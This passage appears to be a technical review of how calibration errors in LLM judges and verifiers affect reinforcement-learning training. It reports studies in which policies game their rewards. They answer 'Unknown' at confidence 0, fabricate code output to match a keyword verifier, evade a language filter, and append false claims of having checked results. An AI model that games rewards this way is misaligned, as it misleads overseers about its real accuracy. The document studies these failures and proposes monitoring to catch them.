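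RLCR trains the stated confidence, as PPO-M and PPO-C do, and Damani and colleagues did not measure its effect on token probabilities. They did measure the token probabilities of answers from the policy trained with the plain reward. On HotpotQA, these had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. Platt scaling on those probabilities might have done as well as RLCR there with very little computation. But on the other six datasets, their AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR, and no fitted correction would close that gap.

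### Giving up accuracy to look calibrated

The Brier term works only when combined with a large enough reward for a right answer. On its own, it gives a perfect score to a policy that gives an answer certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0. If the log loss replaces the Brier term, a policy that is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.6 earns $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$ on average, which is less than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

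Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is optimal if

$$c\,f'(c) + (1-c)\,g'(c) = 0$$

with $f$ rising and $g$ falling. An honest policy then earns $c f(c) + (1-c) g(c)$, and the derivative of this is $f(c) - g(c)$. A better answer therefore never pays less as long as $f$ is at least as high as $g$ at every confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, it is enough to check this at a confidence near 0. RLCR passes with nothing to spare, because both rewards are 0 there. Doubling the weight of the Brier term breaks the condition, and wrong answers then pay better whenever the policy's chance of being right is below 50%.

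They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each reward. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing and on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward for a right answer; for a wrong one | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$; $0$ | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| $1-(1-c)^2$; $-c^2$ (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
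| $1-2(1-c)^2$; $-2c^2$ | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| $1+\ln c$; $\ln(1-c)$ | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| $-(1-c)^2$; $-c^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the policies learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath but barely changed on BigMath, so training doesn't always lead a policy to this loophole. Closing the loophole doesn't guarantee good results either, since training with another reward that met the conditions reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems. All the models in these tests had about 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the confidence was again a stated number.

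A judge that rates other models' answers can't exploit this loophole because it has no control over whether those answers are right, so Li and colleagues could safely train their judges with the Brier term alone.

### A calibration term in preference training

CATTO, from Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, does act on token probabilities. It adds a penalty to DPO, which by itself constrains only the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Let $c$ be the probability of the model's most likely token at some position, $p^*$ the probability of the token in the training answer, and $\bar p$ that of its strongest competitor. The penalty at that position is

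$$\tilde z\,(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)\,c, \qquad \tilde z = \sigma(p^* - \bar p)$$

Here $\tilde z$ is a smooth approximation of whether the model's prediction is right. The method averages the penalty over the tokens of each answer. For the rejected answer, it swaps $\tilde z$ and $1 - \tilde z$, which increases the penalty for confidence in that answer's tokens.

The penalty approximates the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is never smaller than the ECE. But reducing an upper bound does not always reduce the quantity below it. If a token is right 60% of the time, the average absolute difference is

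$$0.6\,(1-c) + 0.4\,c = 0.6 - 0.2\,c$$

The expected penalty is 0.48 at the calibrated confidence of 0.6 but only 0.40 at a confidence of 1, where the ECE is 0.4. The penalty is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and on preferred answers it rewards certainty, as RLVR does. Any improvement probably comes from the rejected answers, where it rewards lower confidence.

Parikh and colleagues tested CATTO with Qwen3-4B on five tasks in which the model picks a label after some reasoning. CATTO had lower ECE than DPO on all five, with reductions ranging from 2.2 points (from 24.7% to 22.5% on ANLI, a test of logical inference) to 7.6 points (from 26.7% to 19.1% on SNLI, a similar test). Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points and rose by 3.2 on SNLI. CATTO required negligible extra computation, whereas an earlier method that recalibrates the model after DPO takes 18 to 39 times as much computation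 as DPO.

The remaining ECE of 15% to 26% is still large. The comparison is also unfair to temperature scaling, which Parikh and colleagues applied only to the SFT model. That model's accuracy changed by up to 2.8 points, which can't happen when a temperature only rescales the probabilities of fixed answers. They used greedy decoding to evaluate the other methods but not temperature scaling, so the temperature probably affected which answers the model gave. Before adding CATTO, a developer should fit a temperature to the ordinary DPO model's probabilities on a few hundred labelled answers and measure the remaining calibration error.

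## Checking whether miscalibration changes what is learned

Recalibrating a judge takes little time, but it may not change the trained policy, because the training algorithm cancels some errors in the rewards and others are too small to matter. A developer can do some of the checks for this before training but has to do the rest during the run.

### What the advantage cancels

Suppose a judge's error turns the correct rewards $r_i$ for one prompt into $c\,r_i + d$, with $c$ positive. The group-relative advantage is then

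$$\frac{(c\,r_i + d) - (c\,\bar r + d)}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct rewards. Subtracting the mean removes $d$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $c$. Both numbers can differ between prompts, so a judge that adds 0.1 to every answer on legal questions and nothing on medical ones does no harm here. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so $c$ stays and acts as a supervision weight on the prompt.

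Errors that change the spacing between rewards do not cancel. Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05, and the developer applies Platt scaling (a slope $a$ and a shift $b$ on the log-odds) with $a = 0.718$ and $b = -0.799$. The advantages here are differences from the group's mean, without division:

| Answer | Raw score | Corrected score | Raw advantage | Corrected advantage |
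|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

The correction keeps the answers in the same order but triples the third answer's penalty. With division by the standard deviation, that answer's advantage moves from −0.13 to −0.46. The correction can also change the sign of an advantage. If the third answer's raw score were 0.70, its advantage would be 0.03 before the correction and −0.10 after it, so training would make the answer more probable with the raw score and less probable with the corrected one.

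Group size matters too. If each prompt has two answers and the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so a correction that preserves the order of the scores has no effect.

A developer can run this comparison before training. The labelled answers used to fit the correction already come in groups, so computing each group's advantages with both raw and corrected scores takes only a few lines of code. In the four-answer example, the two sets of advantages have a correlation of 0.98. If the correlation is that high in most groups and few advantages change sign, recalibration probably won't change the policy much.

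The division can also magnify noise. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge with rewards that include a calibration term. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts favoured the same side, so their rewards differed only through small differences in calibration. The paper therefore subtracts the mean but omits the division.

### One judge, several rewards

Experiments that keep the same judge and change only the reward formula show that the spacing between rewards can affect how much a model improves. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small model to write answers that a stronger model would mistake for its own. The reward was the log of the probability that the stronger model assigned to having written the answer. Several other functions of the same probability produced smaller improvements, even though training divided the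 rewards by their standard deviation, which removes differences in scale.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to avoid harmful answers, using a commercial judge called Jev that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. One reward was 1 minus this probability. The other was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They used a separate safety classifier to count harmful answers that Jev had given a very low probability of being harmful.

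With the probability as the reward, these answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run. With the rounded reward, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Rounding left all eight rewards equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability, so the policy had fewer examples to learn from. Rounding also gave a harmful answer with a probability of 0.45 the same reward as a harmless one with a probability of 0.01.

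### Two recalibrated judges and an answer key

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) came closest to testing whether a better calibrated judge trains a better policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they recommend. The judge is a decision model, a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer that gives a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. They call their training method reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards (RLCDR).

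The decision model grew out of Qwen3.8-27B, and they used that model as an ordinary judge for comparison. It saw the same prompt, and they read its token probabilities for the option letters. For both judges, they averaged over the two orders of the options and fitted Platt scaling to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to MATH problems. They then froze the correction. (The values of $a$ and $b$ in the four-answer example are the ones they fitted to the ordinary judge.)

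The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 updates, writing eight answers to each of 32 problems per update. Every run used the Dr. GRPO loss, so the scale of the rewards mattered. Only the reward differed between runs. One run used random rewards, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards carry no information. The calibration columns show each judge's calibration on the answers the policy wrote during that judge's run.

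| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | | |

Training with either judge clearly beat no training, and training with the decision model matched training with the answer key, even though the decision model saw no reference answers. But the decision model's 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge was not significant (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1 points), and each reward had only one run. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint gave 74.85% and 73.90%, so evaluation noise alone could account for much of the lead.

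Halving the calibration error therefore improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. One reason is that 57% of the groups contained only right answers or only wrong ones, and neither judge's scores were useful there. Another is that much of the ordinary judge's error came from scoring answers too low overall. Its mean reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's accuracy, and ECE is always at least as large as that gap. If the judge scored all the answers to a prompt too low by the same amount, the error cancelled out. If it scored mainly the right answers too low, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers shrank, which makes updates smaller but does not reverse them.

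The two judges also ranked answers differently. In groups with exactly one right answer, the decision model ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%. The policies may have learned somewhat different habits as a result. The average answer grew from 837 tokens to about 1,050 when the reward came from the decision model or the answer key, but only to 856 when it came from the ordinary judge.

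None of this shows what recalibration contributes, because Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated both judges and never trained on uncorrected scores. Their experiment compares two ways of reading probabilities from related models. To test recalibration, a developer would train with a judge's raw scores and again with its corrected scores, using several random seeds for each. MATH500 would be too small to measure an effect of 1.3 points. Reducing the interval's half-width to 1.3 points would take about twice as many test questions, even without counting the variation between seeds.

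### Corrections that did not carry over

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. The decision model became overconfident on these problems, giving the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being right when only 17% were. After 50 updates, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

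They blame the shortfall on overconfidence, but the reward in this run was also weak because it gave wrong answers partial credit for the steps before their first error. Right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 when the answer key sets the reward. A run with the same judge and no partial credit would show how much of the shortfall comes from overconfidence.

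The Platt correction also did badly outside mathematics. This table gives ECE before and after applying the correction fitted on MATH answers:

| Test | Ordinary judge, before | After | Decision model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (used for the fit) | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.199 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
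| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.088 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

The correction made the ordinary judge worse in all four new domains. The decision model improved in all of them but remained poor on programming, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right. Refitting with 100 labelled programming answers reduced its ECE there from 0.142 to 0.090.

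The share of right answers in the calibration set probably explains part of the failure. Only 36% of the MATH answers in that set were right, so the ordinary judge's correction lowers scores, turning 0.50 into 0.31. The corrected scores are too low for programming, where 60% of the answers were right. Conversely, the decision model's scores were too high on the hard problems, where 17% of the answers were right.

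If only the share of right answers changes, and the judge's scores for right answers and for wrong answers keep the same distributions, the developer can repair the fit without new scores. Going from 36% to 17% changes the log-odds by

$$\log\frac{0.17}{0.83} - \log\frac{0.36}{0.64} = -1.01$$

and adding this to $b$ turns a corrected score of 0.50 into 0.27. The policy's accuracy also changes during training, so the same adjustment can keep a correction roughly up to date. The assumption often fails when the questions come from another field, and the developer then needs new labels.

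### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Several studies suggest that training tolerates much larger errors than these. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the unit-test results used as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers with probability $p$. They then measured each trained model's average unit-test reward on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

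The policy trained on correct results scored 0.890. With $p$ up to 0.20, the average loss was less than 1 percentage point, and at 0.30 it was about 2 points. The uncertainty at $p = 0.20$ is larger than the loss, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting a whole group turns every advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)\,A_i + p\,(-A_i) = (1 - 2p)\,A_i$$

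At $p = 0.20$ this is $0.6\,A_i$, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction on average. But this kind of noise is unusually mild. If all eight answers in a group are right, inverting all their rewards keeps the rewards equal and causes no update. If the verifier wrongly rejects one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38. With 10% noise, inverting whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for correct results at the same point in training. Inverting the results of single answers reduced the score to 0.863, and inverting single tests reduced it to 0.852.

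The noise was also new each time the policy saw a problem, whereas a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising.

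*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) covers medical, legal and financial questions, where judges grade answers against a list of criteria. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models, using F1, and then trained policies with the judges' rewards. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on the hard medical questions. Training with Gemma's rewards produced one of the best policies, while training with rewards from Qwen3 8B, which was judging its own answers, produced one that scored below the untrained model.

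Agreement did help identify very weak judges. LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54, trained poor policies. Across all tests, Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point of the best available judge on average and cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8% compared with the frontier models. But the researchers picked it after seeing the training results, so a developer couldn't have chosen it by F1 alone. F1 counts verdicts on separate criteria, while the policy learns from differences between total scores of answers to the same prompt.

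Earlier in 2026, Zhu and Kang presented evidence against noise tolerance in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined the data behind one of several 2025 reports that training on entirely wrong reference answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones, and no better than when rewarded for formatting alone.

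Averaged over mathematics benchmarks, the damage grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Five variants of GRPO did not prevent it. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 of 600 training examples from a dataset of database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

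The wrong references in the mathematics experiment came from the policy's starting model, so the policy could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher with them than with correct references. A judge from the same family as the policy could have a similar effect if it makes the same mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that most of these disagreements come from different kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else, such as the answer's wording or the question's topic.

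For random errors, let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,y$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes $\rho^+$, and the factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ scales what is left. If a verifier accepts 33.6% of wrong answers ($\rho^+$) and rejects 16.2% of right ones ($\rho^-$), $J$ is 0.50. Learning goes in the right direction when $J$ is positive, stalls when it is zero and reverses when it is negative. A positive $J$ does not guarantee a good result, because slower learning can leave a policy short of its best accuracy when training ends. In one of the reviewed studies, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, although $J$ was 0.4.

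The same formula works for a judge's probabilities if $m_1$ is the mean reward for right answers and $m_0$ is the mean reward for wrong ones. The factor is then $m_1 - m_0$. A judge that averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.65 on wrong ones has the same factor, 0.30, as a judge that averages 0.45 and 0.15, regardless of their calibration errors.

Systematic errors need a different analysis because the policy can change how often they occur. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted every right answer and also any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost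 to zero.

To explain the difference, they average the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$ under the perfect verifier. Common patterns with a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, and common patterns with a positive $C(t)$ mostly led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear during training.

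The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right number, and accuracy reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then limited these accepted wrong answers to ones that were too high, or to ones that were too low. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the resulting policies were worse because the errors now pushed answers in one direction.

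Rejecting right answers did much less harm. One verifier rejected every answer in English, but the policies learned to get around it. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

### A calibrated judge can still be exploited

ECE averages over all the answers with similar scores, so it can hide an error that affects only a few of them. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.90 and 90 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on this group. Five of the answers end with "I have checked this result", and only two of those five are right. If the phrase raises scores, the policy will learn to add it. Suppose half the answers with this score come to contain the phrase, while accuracy with and without it stays the same. Only 66% of the answers are then right, and the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.24.

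The judge, Jev, had an ECE of 0.014 on one set of labelled answers, but it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Lee and colleagues examined whether training would exploit these one-sided errors. They measured both the share of the remaining harmful answers that Jev passed and the number of harmful answers it passed per 100 responses. The share rose in most comparisons because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, but the number fell in all 11 runs with the probability reward. The share alone would have suggested that the policy was exploiting Jev.

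A developer can look for likely weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) multiplies how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploited pattern in only six of those runs.

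To estimate the product, the developer can take the wrong answers with the highest rewards from the calibration set and group them by shared features. An empty answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time matters little if the policy never writes one. A false claim to have checked the result, which the judge accepts 30% of the time, matters more if it appears in a fifth of the answers.

A judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers also affects how far a policy exploits it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 combinations of judge and policy on GSM8K. The judge accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 combinations where acceptance was recorded, but no policy's accuracy on new questions rose by more than 4 points. Policies exploited judges less deeply when the judges had a higher AUROC (rank correlation −0.69).

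### What to log during a run

As with confidence rewards, the judge's mean reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. The developer therefore needs true labels for some of the policy's new answers at every checkpoint, for example every 25 updates. A program can supply these labels if it can check the answers against reference answers. Otherwise, people should label at least part of the sample. When Lee and colleagues had people check answers that a safety classifier had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, the people judged only 13.3% of them harmful.

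| What to log | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Falls at two checkpoints in a row while the mean reward rises | Stop, and return to the best checkpoint |
| Mean reward minus accuracy on new answers | Rises by more than 0.05 from its starting value | Pause, and look for a pattern in the overrated answers |
| Mean reward of right answers minus that of wrong answers to the same question | Approaches zero or becomes negative | Stop, and replace the judge or the questions |
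| Share of questions solved at least once in several attempts | Falls below the untrained policy's share | Stop if the policy needs to keep learning later |
| Answer length and common phrases among the highest rewards | One pattern spreads quickly | Pause, and label answers with and without it |
| Judge's scores on a fixed set of labelled answers | Change by more than repeated scoring would explain | Pause, because the judge has changed |

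These limits are starting points, and the right values depend on how many answers the developer labels. With a Brier score like the decision model's 0.077, the difference between reward and outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.28 per answer. If the developer labels 400 answers to different questions at each checkpoint, the change between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.02, so a change of 0.05 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 answers, the standard error is 0.04, and a limit of 0.05 would cause many false alarms.

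A stable gap between reward and accuracy is no reason to stop training. In the main run, the decision model's mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's accuracy, and the policy kept improving. A widening gap is more worrying, especially if the reward increasingly exceeds accuracy. It also helps to plot the gap separately for easy and hard questions, since averaging can hide overconfidence on the hard ones.

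The fourth row can reveal damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Zhu and Kang's policy trained on wrong references was more accurate than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but it solved fewer problems with several attempts. Gupta and Joshi advise against using the policy's entropy as a sign that training is going well.

The fixed set in the last row matters for hosted judges because a provider can update a model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes rescoring a few human-labelled answers at regular intervals. The answers and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. Rescoring is cheap. When Jev's provider released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 answers for 14 cents and found that the two versions agreed on at least 98% of the answers in every dataset.

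### After stopping a run

If the rewards are too high or too low but the judge still ranks answers to the same question well, the developer can refit the correction on the newly labelled answers and continue from the best checkpoint. Refitting also changes the size of the updates if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the developer may need to adjust the learning rate.

Refitting a correction on the score alone can't remove a pattern that the policy has learned to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect verifier for some of the updates instead. Using it for one update in ten was enough to get past a plateau. In the case that led to collapse, that only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using the verifier for every second update. Where true labels are too expensive for that, the developer has to change the judge or its prompt, test it on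 answers that contain the pattern, and restart from a checkpoint saved before the pattern spread.
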